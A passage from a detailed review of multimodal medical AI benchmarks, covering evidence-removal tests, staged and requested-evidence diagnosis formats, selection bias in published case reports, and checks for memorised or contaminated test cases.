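Claude Opus 4.5 often diagnosed heart traces correctly while describing them wrongly, so a model's explanation does not reliably show which evidence it used. A more direct test is to remove one type of evidence from a case, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. The simplest version removes the images from a single-image benchmark. A case with a history, blood results, a CT scan and a biopsy allows at least four such tests.

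### What removal can and can't show

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy, or the probability it gives each answer, before and after removing a piece of evidence. Probabilities can reveal smaller effects because they can shift without changing the model's top answer. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Phyllodes Tumor Classification from Ultrasound and Clinical Data* (2025) blanked out each input to a breast tumour classifier and recorded how far its estimate of malignancy moved. The ultrasound images accounted for 63% of the movement and the clinical data for 37%. These shares give only the relative size of the two effects. A patient whose probability moved by 0.063 and 0.037 gets the same shares as one whose probability moved by 0.63 and 0.37.

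A removal test measures how much one trained model depends on some evidence, which can differ from how useful the evidence is. In *EarlyDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write diagnoses from emergency department records. When they cut the records down to demographic details and the main complaint, the model's F1 score fell from 0.51 to 0.34. (F1 combines the share of a model's diagnoses that are right with the share of the right diagnoses that it finds.) They treat 0.34 as a minimum because a model trained on the shorter records would probably score higher.

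Removing a finding also understates its importance when it overlaps with other evidence. In the invented lung case, a perfect reasoner would give granulomatosis with polyangiitis a probability of 0.98 with all three findings, still 0.98 without the CT scan, 0.93 without the biopsy and 0.75 without the blood test. Removing the biopsy changes little because the blood test already points to the same diagnosis, but the biopsy alone would raise the probability from 0.33 to 0.74.

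Removal tests identify the input that a decision depends on but not the cues within it, as *UniMod* (2026) acknowledges about its own tests. A model's output might change when an X-ray is removed because the model relied on a hospital's marker in the corner. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tried to narrow down the cues by separately covering the relevant part of each chest X-ray, covering an irrelevant part, and swapping in another patient's X-ray with the same label. If a model reads the X-ray properly, its output should change when the relevant part is covered and stay mostly the same in the other two tests.

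### Evidence Sensitivity

MEDSYN provides most of its evidence both as images and as expert-written findings, so Chen and colleagues could run each removal test twice, once with each form. They wanted to know whether a model gives a biopsy the same weight when it sees the slide as when it reads the pathologist's description. They call their measure Evidence Sensitivity.

It starts with the probabilities that a model gives to the four answer options. Let P be those probabilities with all the evidence, Q the probabilities after removing one evidence type, and M the average of P and Q. The sensitivity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q:

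S = ½ × Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

Each sum runs over the answer options. With logarithms in base 2, S is 0 if the removal leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and 1 if it moves all of the probability to options that previously had none.

The numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, the model starts from the same probabilities whether it gets the microscopy as text or as images.

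| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| Without the microscopy text | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.096 |
| Without the microscopy images | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

For the text, M is (0.425, 0.325, 0.125, 0.125). The sum is 0.094 for P and 0.099 for Q, and adding half of each gives 0.096. Removing the text description makes the model switch from option A to option B, while removing the slide hardly affects its output.

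Chen and colleagues then summarise the mismatch over all the cases with a normalised mean squared error:

Error = Σ (S_image − S_text)² ÷ Σ S_text²

The sums are over the cases. For the single case above, the error is (0.003 − 0.096)² ÷ 0.096², or about 0.94. If the model reacted equally to the slide and the description in every case, the error would be 0.

The sensitivity does not depend on which answer is correct, so it cannot distinguish evidence that helps the model from evidence that misleads it. Suppose option A is correct. In the example, removing the microscopy text lowers the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.25, so the text helps the model. If removing the text raised the probability from 0.25 to 0.60, the text would be misleading the model, but the sensitivity would be the same.

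A good model could reasonably give the written findings more weight than the slide, because the findings sometimes interpret the slide as well as describe it. Equal sensitivity to the two is therefore not quite the right target.

### Errors close to 1

A model that ignored images would have an image sensitivity of 0 in every case and an error of exactly 1. Chen and colleagues report average errors of 0.93 to 0.98 for the three models they tested, all with about 7 billion parameters. The table lists the errors by evidence type, followed by the average error excluding X-rays and the accuracy on the four-option task.

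| | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Lingshu-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Clinical photographs | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| CT | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| MRI | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Laboratory tables | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| X-ray | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Average without X-ray | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy (%) | 38.7 | 36.9 | 33.9 |

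An error near 1 doesn't prove that a model ignores images. A model that was twice as sensitive to images as to text in every case would also score exactly 1, and one three times as sensitive would score 4. When Chen and colleagues plotted the two sensitivities against each other, most points lay close to one axis or the other, so in most cases a model reacted to losing the text or the image, but not both.

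It's hard to tell why a model's answers would change when an X-ray is removed but not when an expert's description of it is removed. The model may have used a detail that the description left out, or it may have responded to the change in the number of images, whatever they showed. Replacing the X-ray with one from another patient, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations.

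Under this scoring, a model can improve its score by using less of the evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has errors of 1.15 for laboratory tables and 1.23 for X-rays. If it ignored both completely, those errors would fall to 1 and its average error would drop to 0.91, the best of the three.

Chen and colleagues report that models with lower average error are more accurate. The three models fit this pattern, but three unrelated pairs of numbers would do so one time in six. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are also related, since both build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The pattern breaks when X-rays are excluded, because HuatuoGPT-Vision, the most accurate model, then has the highest error by a small margin. This is too little evidence to establish that closing the gap between images and text makes models more accurate.

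The microscopy results are more convincing. In over 70% of cases, each model reacted less when the slide was removed than when its description was removed (77.6% for HuatuoGPT-Vision). Microscopy still has the lowest error of any evidence type, but the two results are compatible. A model that reacted a fifth as strongly to the slide as to the text in every case would have an error of 0.64, about what Lingshu scored. So the models seem to get something from the slides, but much less than from a pathologist's descriptions of them.

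### Taking away the history

In the most surprising removal test in MEDSYN, Chen and colleagues removed the patient's history and physical examination, which the models always get as text, and left the pictures. As a control, they replaced the text with random tokens (the small units into which models divide text) of the same total length. The numbers in brackets show how many more of the 398 questions each model answered correctly.

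| Model | With history (%) | Without history (%) | With random text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 36.9 | 44.0 (+28) | 41.7 (+19) |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 38.7 | 42.2 (+14) | 39.7 (+4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9 | 34.4 (+2) | 34.7 (+3) |

Lingshu's gain of 28 questions when the history is removed is probably real. HuatuoGPT-Vision's gain of 14 could be chance, because removing the history will change many answers in both directions, and Qwen's gain of 2 is negligible. Lingshu's result is a sign of a weakness in the model, because an ideal reasoner could ignore whatever didn't help and so would never do worse on average with more true information.

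Chen and colleagues propose that models rely too heavily on text, so a coherent history distracts them from more informative images. They used random text to check whether the length of the history was the problem instead. Lingshu kept about two thirds of its gain when random text of the same length replaced the history, so the meaning of the text does seem to matter for that model. HuatuoGPT-Vision lost most of its gain, which length explains at least as well as meaning.

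They also examined attention, the weights that control how much each token contributes. They divided the average attention per token in the history, and in the images, by the average over the whole input. Text tokens got much more attention than image tokens. When random text replaced the history, the gap narrowed, and attention to images rose markedly in Lingshu's deeper layers. But attention weights add up to a fixed total, so if a model attends less to random text, other tokens must get more attention, whether or not the model makes better use of them. The evidence would be stronger if attention to images had risen most in the cases where Lingshu's answer went from wrong to right.

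Text can lower accuracy outside medicine too. *PURE* (2026) describes a similar test in which ten models compared listings that had both images and titles. On one task, removing the images lowered average accuracy by 8.8 points, while removing the titles raised it by 2.7. The models sometimes mistook trivial differences in wording for real conflicts. Only six of the ten improved without titles, so the effect wasn't universal there either.

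### Pointing models at the slides

Because the models underused microscopy images, Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they wrote a new prompt in which they called pathology images "the gold standard for diagnosis" and told the model to give them "PRIMARY WEIGHT". Second, they tried further training on 3,000 examples, in two versions. For general training, they drew all the examples at random from PubMedVision, a collection of medical images. For targeted training, they replaced half of these with microscopy examples from another dataset.

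| Change | Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9 | 34.7 | 3 |
| Pathology prompt | Lingshu-7B | 36.9 | 38.4 | 6 |
| Pathology prompt | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 38.7 | 38.9 | 1 |
| General training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9 | 34.7 | 3 |
| Targeted training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9 | 35.4 | 6 |
| Targeted training | Lingshu-7B | 36.9 | 40.7 | 15 |

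The prompt raised accuracy by 0.25 to 1.51 percentage points, or one to six of the 398 questions. If it had flipped 36 answers between right and wrong at random, the model would have ended up with at least six more correct answers about one time in five. All three models improved, and their microscopy errors fell slightly (from 0.73 to 0.67 for Qwen), so the prompt may well have had the intended effect on how they weigh slides. The accuracy gains are too small to show that this led to better diagnoses.

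Chen and colleagues write that targeted training doubled the gain from general training. That is true, but the two gains differ by only three questions. The microscopy examples also came from narrated teaching videos, so the two training sets differed in more than their share of slides. Lingshu's gain of 15 questions is more impressive, but there is no general-training result for Lingshu to compare it with, and Lingshu gained almost twice as much when the history was removed.

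The prompt is also an odd way to fix a failure to combine evidence, because it tells the model to base its diagnosis mainly on one type of evidence. If the prompt works, this may be because the biopsy alone is enough to diagnose many of the cases.

### Why MedReaMM points the other way

Wei and colleagues ran removal tests on MedReaMM and got the opposite result for text. They tested models with the patient's records, the images and the short captions together, with each pair of these, and with the records or the images alone. Models found the main diagnosis less often when any of the three was missing.

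MedReaMM's "records" cover much more than MEDSYN's history, including test results that the original report gave in words and that MEDSYN's history leaves out. Removing the records can therefore remove the decisive test result. The records and images aren't perfectly separated, since the *Dataset Card for MedReaMM* shows that the images include some tables, which remain when the records are removed.

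The tasks also differ. In MedReaMM, a model has to come up with ten diseases itself, and without a history it may have little idea where to begin. MEDSYN gives the model four similar diagnoses to choose from. A history that fits all four can't help much in choosing between them, and it can mislead the model if it fits a wrong one best. The six-month-old boy with bowel bleeding has a classic history for intussusception, but his blood results suggest a problem that began earlier. A model that never read the history would not be misled toward intussusception.

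MEDSYN also has about three times as many images per case as MedReaMM, so a model still has a good deal of evidence when the text is removed.

Given these differences, both results can be right. A history can be essential for generating possible diagnoses but useless, or even harmful, for choosing among four similar ones. Running MEDSYN's list task without the history would test this directly, as would removing only the history from MedReaMM's records and keeping the test results. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley et al., 2023) had already concluded that the use of text largely drives such models' accuracy, "for better and worse".

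It's also unclear whether larger models would do better without the patient's history. All three models in MEDSYN's test are small, and two barely improved or may have improved by chance. In *IMCBench* (2026), which tests medical conversations about images, removing the history lowered safety scores by an average of 0.23 on a five-point scale, though one model, Nova 2 Lite Think, scored 0.14 higher without it.

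Average accuracy falls without the images if some cases depend on them, even if most of the others don't. Wei and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from their drops in accuracy that each kind of input is necessary for reliable diagnosis.

Their last test kept the records and images but gave each image a caption from a different case. Models did worse than with no captions. Wei and colleagues infer that models rely on captions to make use of the images. A simpler reading is that the models treated the wrong captions as correct, since a caption might describe a chest CT as a liver biopsy. MEDSYN's random text did less harm, probably because it contained no claims about the patient.

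### Each type of evidence on its own

None of these tests shows whether a case needed integration. Removing a biopsy may change a model's answer a lot because the model combined the biopsy with the CT scan, or because it used only the biopsy. Researchers would have to give the model the biopsy alone to tell which. If it still answers correctly, the case doesn't test integration.

MEDSYN has no such results. MedReaMM comes closer with its records-only and images-only runs, but the records mix the history with test results, and the images mix scans with microscope slides. If a slide alone settled the diagnosis, the images-only run would not separate its effect from that of the scans.

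Researchers who build classifiers do report what each input contributes. *JI-ADF* (2026), which classifies skin lesions, gives results for ordinary photographs, magnified photographs and patient data, separately and in every combination. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.799 for ordinary photographs alone, 0.807 for magnified photographs alone and 0.796 for patient data alone. The two kinds of photograph together reached 0.866. Adding patient data left the AUC at 0.866 but raised the share of positive cases that the classifier detected from 46% to 54%.

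For question-and-answer benchmarks, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, offer a formula that would suit medical cases. They estimate the probability of a correct answer with the image alone, with the text alone and with both, and subtract the better of the two single results from the result with both. The same subtraction works with more than two evidence types:

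Gain from combining = result with all the evidence − best result with any one type

In the invented lung case, a perfect reasoner gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.98 with all the evidence and 0.91 with the blood test alone, a gain of only 0.07. In the altered version, the CT scan and the blood test each leave two diseases tied at 0.49, but together they give the right diagnosis a probability of 0.92, a gain of 0.43. Although both cases include several types of evidence, only the altered one does much to test whether a model can combine them.

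Single-evidence runs can also expose flaws in how a benchmark presents its material. In the non-medical *CrossModalQA* (2026), GPT-4o sometimes did better with the relevant images alone than with both the images and the texts. For some questions, the image showed something the model was supposed to work out from the text first. A MEDSYN case could have the same problem if a figure showed the result of a test that doctors ordered only after they suspected the disease.

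A MEDSYN case has about four types of visual evidence plus the history, so covering them all would take only five more runs per case. It would be better to report average accuracy for each evidence type, using only the cases that include it, than to discard every case that a model gets right in any of the five runs. Discarding them would repeat B-Clean's mistake, since blind guessing alone would remove 76% of cases (1 − 0.75⁵).

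A small gain would still be ambiguous. If a model scores 60% on cases with a biopsy when it sees only the slide, and 61% when it sees everything, then either the other evidence adds little or the model can't use it. To address this, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had people label 3,000 questions from general benchmarks as answerable from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. For MEDSYN, one could have pathologists answer the same questions from the slides alone, and other doctors answer them from everything except the slides.

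## What changes when the evidence arrives in stages or must be requested?

In MEDSYN, MedReaMM and MedThinkVQA, a model receives the whole case at once, including the results of tests that a doctor had to think of ordering. In other benchmarks, the model receives the case one piece at a time or must ask for the evidence.

In the invented lung case, the CT scan fits granulomatosis with polyangiitis and tuberculosis equally well. If the evidence arrives in stages, a model that diagnosed tuberculosis after the scan has to revise its diagnosis when the PR3-ANCA blood test comes back positive. If the model must request its evidence, it also has to choose to order that test, and then decide whether to request a biopsy before giving a final diagnosis.

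| How the evidence arrives | Skill the format adds | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Drawing a conclusion from complete evidence | Whether the model would revise an early guess or order the right tests |
| In fixed turns | Revising a hypothesis | Whether the model would order the right tests |
| On request | Choosing the next test and knowing when to stop | Whether a request for a test that nobody recorded was sensible |

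### Turn by turn

ClinMM-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in July 2026, contains 1,089 published cases with 3,760 images and presents each case over an average of 5.45 turns. The cases cover eight specialties, but 62% come from radiology.

GPT-5, the best of the 15 models and settings tested, gave a completely correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases and a partly correct one in another 45%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was completely correct in 28.7%, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, in 11.2%. An answer counts as completely correct only if both judges, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, give it full marks, and these two models also rank first and second on this measure. Gemini 3 Pro has the second-highest average score but was completely correct in only about 22% of cases. Its answers may have been less specific, but adding a judge from another company would help rule out bias towards the judges'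 own answers.

Yang and colleagues don't report a run in which models got all the evidence for each of the same cases at once, so these scores don't show that revealing it over several turns made the task harder.

The way they prepared the cases may also have changed what the models had to work out. They told GPT-4.1 to record which examinations the doctors had performed but not the results, with "Bone marrow biopsy conducted" as an example. If GPT-4.1 followed this literally, a case could omit a finding such as a heart murmur but still show that a doctor had thought a bone marrow biopsy worthwhile, which is a strong hint of a blood disease.

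### Scoring the reasoning fact by fact

Yang and colleagues also score the explanation behind each diagnosis. A language model splits the explanation and the original report's reasoning into single facts, such as "RPR test is positive", and then matches the two lists. Fact recall is the share of the report's facts that appear in the explanation. Fact density is the share of the explanation's facts that are valid, and hallucination is the share that the report doesn't support.

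Suppose the report gives three reasons for the lung diagnosis: a positive PR3-ANCA test, nodules on CT and granulomas on biopsy. A model mentions the blood test and the nodules, adds that the patient has no fever, which the report doesn't discuss, and wrongly says that the biopsy shows cancer. Its recall is 2/3 and its density is 2/4. Its hallucination score is 2/4 under the definition above, but the matching model is instructed to count only clearly wrong facts, which would make the score 1/4.

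The published scores fit the narrower rule. Gemini 3 Pro has a density of 0.41 and the lowest hallucination score, 0.085. If every unmatched fact counted as a hallucination, the two scores would add up to 1, but they add up to 0.495. About half of Gemini's facts must therefore be absent from the report without being clearly wrong. Some of these will be padding, but others may be good reasons, and the density score penalises both.

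A model can cite the right facts and still get the diagnosis wrong. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same recall (0.524 and 0.527), but Qwen3-VL-32B was completely correct half as often. GPT-5 had the highest recall, at 0.599.

### Five ways to get a case wrong

Yang and colleagues sort the models' failures into five types and give an example of each.

| Failure | Actual disease | Model's diagnosis | What went wrong |
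|---|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis failure | Organising pneumonia linked to smoking | A lung cancer | The model relied on early signs of cancer and overlooked a shrinking lesion and the biopsy |
| Knowledge mapping error | Tick-borne encephalitis | Acute disseminated encephalomyelitis | It recognised the key findings but linked them to the wrong disease |
| Perception error | Chilaiditi syndrome (bowel lying between liver and diaphragm) | A gallbladder infection | It mistook gas in the bowel for gas in the gallbladder |
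| Premature closure | Onychomatricoma (a benign nail tumour) | Melanoma under the nail | It kept its first hypothesis despite later evidence |
| Visual hallucination | A cavernoma (a cluster of abnormal blood vessels) that had bled into the brain | Tapeworm larvae in the brain | It described cysts and a parasite's head that weren't in the images |

In the nail case, a magnified view of the nail, an MRI scan and the pathology all supported a benign tumour, but melanoma remained the model's leading diagnosis. A benchmark that supplied everything at once would record the same wrong answer, but it would not show that the model had reached that answer before receiving this evidence.

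The categories overlap, though. In the pneumonia case, the model also stuck with an early suspicion of cancer, so the case could just as well count as premature closure. Yang and colleagues don't report how common each type is.

In *MedAtlas*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far early mistakes spread. Their 804 cases present imaging in rounds, and later questions depend on earlier findings. One measure, Stage Chain Accuracy, gives more credit the more rounds a model gets entirely right before its first mistake. Another divides a model's second-round accuracy after a first-round mistake by its second-round accuracy after a perfect first round. A ratio of 1 means early mistakes make no difference. On this ratio, GPT-4o scored 1.00, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.78 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 36.6%.

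However, the ratio compares different patients. Cases in which a model fails the first round are probably harder throughout, so the ratio could fall below 1 even if the model's earlier answers had no effect on its later ones. A better test would run each case twice, once with a right first-round answer inserted and once with a wrong one, and compare what the model does next.

### Making the model ask

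*DDx-TRACE* (2026) introduces a benchmark that requires models to request their evidence. It uses neuroradiology cases from Eurorad, the teaching site that also supplied cases for MedThinkVQA. Physicians annotated 211 cases, and the team tested models on 191 of them, excluding 20 that even senior physicians couldn't settle.

A model receives the patient's history and the number of hidden imaging examinations, but not which ones they are. It can request up to six examinations, one per turn, in its own words. A matching program returns the images if the case contains that examination and otherwise returns nothing. After every turn, the model lists four possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1. When it stops, it must also locate the abnormality.

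At least two physicians labelled the examinations in each case as essential, optional or unnecessary, so the team could check whether a model had seen the evidence its diagnosis needed. The table shows some of the 13 models. The diagnosis score is the average mark for the final answer, where 1 is perfect. A diagnosis is "supported" if, at some turn, it earned at least two of the three marks and the model had already seen every essential examination.

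| Model | Diagnosis score | Essential examinations seen (%) | Examinations requested | Supported diagnosis (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.55 | 72 | 2.9 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.54 | 77 | 3.7 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 72 | 3.4 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 71 | 3.4 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.35 | 43 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.17 | 58 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

The first and last columns aren't directly comparable, because a diagnosis score can include partial marks. For a fairer comparison, we can use the team's record of the first turn at which each model's top diagnosis earned two marks, entered as 9 if it never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.36, so it failed in at most 48% of cases. It therefore had a nearly or fully correct diagnosis at some point in at least 52% of cases, but a supported one in only 25.7%.

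In one case, GPT-5.4 Mini correctly diagnosed caudal regression syndrome, in which the lower spine doesn't form properly, and received full marks. But it had made an invalid request and was never given the relevant MRI scans. A benchmark that scored only the diagnosis would count this as a complete success.

The history can be enough to make a diagnosis, so an unsupported diagnosis isn't necessarily a lucky guess. Five models scored 0.26 when tested on the histories alone, compared with 0.39 when they could request images. The definition of "supported" is also strict, since a model fails if it misses one essential examination. Two physicians agreed on an examination's importance only 75% of the time, and most of their disagreements were over whether it was essential or optional. *DDx-TRACE* gives no score for physicians working under the same rules, so it is hard to say how bad 30.9% is.

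The probabilities show how much confidence a model puts in the wrong diseases. By the final turn, GPT-5.4 gave about 59% of its probability to the correct diagnosis or an acceptable alternative, and Gemini 3 Flash gave about 77%. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, but favouritism probably explains little of the gap, because GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of Gemini's marks when GPT-5.4 judged the same answers. Human experts agreed with only 74% of Gemini's marks.

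The team also reports an average over all turns, which should show how well models revise their answers. The team's formula calculates this average from the probabilities, but in single-turn runs the reported value almost exactly equals the diagnosis score. The tables seem to contain a different quantity from the one the paper defines, so they are poor evidence about revision.

### Does it matter how the images arrive?

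The team gave the five models the same cases in several other ways, which is the comparison that ClinMM-Bench lacks.

| What the models received | Average diagnosis score |
|---|---|
| History only | 0.26 |
| Images on request | 0.39 |
| All images at once | 0.42 |
| One examination at a time, in random order | 0.43 |
| One examination at a time, in the physicians' preferred order | 0.44 |
| Images on request, with experts' findings added | 0.58 |

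Showing the images in fixed turns barely changed the average score, whatever the order. A good reasoner would produce this result, because the same evidence should lead to the same conclusion in any order, but it would also happen if models made little use of the later images.

The models scored 0.03 to 0.05 points lower when they had to request the images. Adding the experts' findings raised the score by 0.19, so the models seem to have more trouble reading the images than choosing them. Some of that gain may be leakage, since many Eurorad case descriptions appear to state the diagnosis.

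### Knowing when to stop

GPT-5.4 Mini requested 1.5 examinations per case and obtained fewer than half of the essential ones, so it often stopped too early. MedGemma 27B requested 4.7, but over half of its requests matched nothing. A model may make few requests because it is efficient, overconfident or unable to generate further requests.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) uses written psychiatric cases to test only the decision to stop gathering information and diagnose. At each step, a model either gives a diagnosis or asks for more information, and any request reveals the next part of the case. The model doesn't choose what to ask for, so a poor result can't come from asking for the wrong thing. The team compares when the model stops with the earliest point at which psychiatrists judged the information sufficient. Psychiatrists could also judge that a case never contained enough information,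 an outcome that VQA-RAD and MEDSYN don't allow.

More evidence can also make a model's answer worse. In *ActiveMedAgent*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to request evidence for a larger model, weighing each item's expected benefit against its cost. In 175 cases, the system was right with only some of the evidence, while the same kind of model was wrong with all of it. We would also need the number of cases with the opposite result to tell whether stopping early helped overall.

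### Should models learn to conclude before they learn to ask?

Wei and colleagues defend giving models all the evidence at once. They separate "how to ask" from "how to conclude", and call drawing a conclusion from complete evidence a "necessary prerequisite" for interactive reasoning. They accept that MedReaMM can't test whether a model looks for the right information. Treating this as a prerequisite makes sense, because choosing a useful test requires knowing what its results would mean. A model that didn't associate PR3-ANCA with granulomatosis with polyangiitis would have no reason to order the test.

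*DDx-TRACE* argues that giving a model the complete file hides poor workups, the sequences of tests that lead to a diagnosis. If the decisive scan is already in the file, nobody can tell whether the model would have ordered it. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of simulated patients with several diseases, similarly argues that doctors must decide what to find out next from partial information. A complete file also contains clues that the doctor didn't have at the start. For example, the presence of a PR3-ANCA result shows that somebody suspected inflamed blood vessels.

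In *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model both requests and interprets evidence, a wrong diagnosis could come from either step. They therefore disclose evidence in a fixed order and hold back the most revealing results, such as genetic tests, until the model has described the images. On 24 cases, o4-mini scored 4.5 out of 5 for coherence but 2.3 for using the evidence that mattered. Its F1 score for the final diagnosis was 0.35, even though it had already received the revealing results.

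*DDx-TRACE* gives Wei and colleagues some support, since the models gained little from receiving all the images without having to ask. In *DynamicDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. Their models received videos of 71 patients with neurological signs such as tremor, then asked questions and ordered tests. Accuracy rose by 39 to 59 points, to between 73% and 93%, when the researchers supplied the decisive test results instead of making the models order them.

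The form of the evidence probably explains much of the difference. One benchmark gave models raw scans to interpret, while the other gave them test results in words. Supplying only the decisive results also showed the models which ones mattered. Choosing tests may therefore be the main difficulty when the results are already interpreted, and a smaller one when the model has to read the scans itself. A high score on MedReaMM would be good evidence that a model can draw conclusions from a complete file, but weak evidence that it could have gathered the information itself.

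### Tests that nobody recorded

A case report contains only the tests that its doctors ran and its authors chose to publish. In *DDx-TRACE*, an average of 26% of requests matched nothing. Some were repeated or too vague, but others may have been for sensible examinations that the case didn't include, which the team acknowledges are also counted as unmatched. Each unmatched request uses up one of the six allowed, so a model can lose points for requesting a sensible test that the original doctors didn't run.

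Models can request only imaging. If a brain scan suggests an infection, a doctor may want a spinal fluid test, but a model that requests one gets nothing. The benchmark is therefore a better test of choosing between scans than of combining scans with laboratory results.

Li and colleagues point out that missing tests can also give away the answer. If only the tests in the report return results, a model can get clues to the diagnosis from which requests succeed. To address this, they gave all cases with the same kind of sign the same list of tests. Annotators or a language model, given the diagnosis, filled in the missing results with those expected for that disease, usually a normal result or "not performed".

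But these expected results can become clues themselves. Li and colleagues found that watching the video raised accuracy by 14.9 points on average, but by only 10.1 when they neutralised the filled-in results. About a third of the video's apparent benefit therefore depended on results that didn't come from a patient. Researchers could check either benchmark by showing doctors a sample of the unmatched requests, without the diagnosis, and asking which ones they would have made.

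## Do scores on published cases carry over to ordinary patients?

Case reports leave out most patients as well as most tests. Journals rarely publish routine cases, such as pneumonia that clears up with antibiotics. Wei and colleagues write that reports in leading journals typically describe rare, atypical or multi-system disease. Yang and colleagues warn against treating ClinMM-Bench scores as a direct estimate of performance on common diagnoses. Scores could also fail to carry over because the cases were in the models' training data, or because benchmarks include a few chosen images instead of the whole scan.

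### The patients who get written up

The mix of patients affects which answer is right. In the invented lung case, the three diseases were equally likely before testing, and a positive PR3-ANCA test alone raised the probability of granulomatosis with polyangiitis to 0.91. If instead 1% of a general hospital's patients with lung nodules had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, 33% had tuberculosis and 66% had metastatic cancer, the same result would raise the probability of granulomatosis with polyangiitis only to 0.19, and cancer would still be the most likely diagnosis at 0.44. A model that always answered "granulomatosis with polyangiitis" after a positive test could do well on published cases and be wrong for about four in five of the patients who test positive at this hospital.

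Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, made a benchmark from 1,407 recent case reports and had clinicians label each case as rare or common. For most models, accuracy on the two groups differed by no more than five points, and GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 did better on the rare cases. This is some evidence that rarity alone doesn't affect scores much. But a common disease usually gets into a journal because it took an uncommon form, so even the "common" cases may not resemble ordinary patients.

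Authors and editors also select the material within each case. In MedThinkVQA, clinicians judged that 88% of the images they reviewed supported the diagnosis. By contrast, *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. The scans had a median of 163 frames per case, and a radiologist picked out a median of two key images. Some of the other frames will show the same abnormality from slightly higher or lower, but many will show nothing wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that hospital records are often noisier and less complete than the reports they used.

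### Has the model seen the case before?

The *NEJM*, Eurorad and PubMed Central have been putting cases online for years, so a model may remember a case instead of working it out. Yao and colleagues checked MedThinkVQA for this using MELD, the Memorization Effects Levenshtein Detector. MELD gives the model the first half of a question's text and has it continue, then counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the continuation into the real second half. They found only 20% to 24% similarity between the two.

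Similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the real second half

Yao and colleagues compared the real second half of each case with every stretch of the same length near the start of the model's continuation and kept the best match. If the second half has 200 characters and the best match differs from it by 150 edits, the similarity is 25%. No case reached the high-risk mark of 50% for any of the seven models tested. Unrelated passages of English would probably score around 20%, because they share many letters in roughly the same order.

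This is good evidence that those seven models couldn't recite the cases, though they may still have remembered the diagnoses. Yao and colleagues accept that the test could miss heavy paraphrasing. It also doesn't check whether the models recognized the images, and the seven models didn't include the benchmark's top scorers, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

It is also unclear what the team ran. The algorithm in their appendix splits each question as described above, but the accompanying text describes comparing the models' ordinary answers with the questions. If the text is right, the result is weak evidence about memory, because the model was given the whole question and could repeat it or not.

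*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tested methods for detecting contamination as well as the models themselves. One method uses the order in which a dataset lists its questions. A model that was not trained on the dataset should assign the published order no higher probability than a random one, so the study compared the published order with 10,000 shuffles. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models assigned the published order a higher probability than random orders, but BLIP-2, an older model that is very unlikely to have trained on medical questions, did not. The study found no sign of exposure to VQA-RAD in the four models it tested on that dataset.

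Comparison with BLIP-2 also revealed false alarms. The model LLaVA-OneVision favoured the published order of PathVQA, but so did BLIP-2, probably because the file groups questions by microscope slide. Two other detectors, which look for questions that are unusually easy for a model, flagged BLIP-2 much as they flagged the others. Xu and colleagues therefore advise against relying on either detector without a comparison model that can't have been trained on the data. The MELD check on MedThinkVQA did not include such a model.

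All the models in this audit were small and open. The order test requires the probability a model gives to a text. Companies often don't reveal these probabilities for their leading models, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat the test on them.

### Cases newer than the model

A simpler approach, used in the study of German medical exams, is to compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff. In a pilot study for LiveClin, Wang and colleagues made questions from case reports, with 200 cases from each of five half-year periods between early 2023 and early 2025. A case counted as right only if the model answered every question about it correctly. GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right in the periods its training covered, and its score was nearly 10 points lower in the period after its cutoff.

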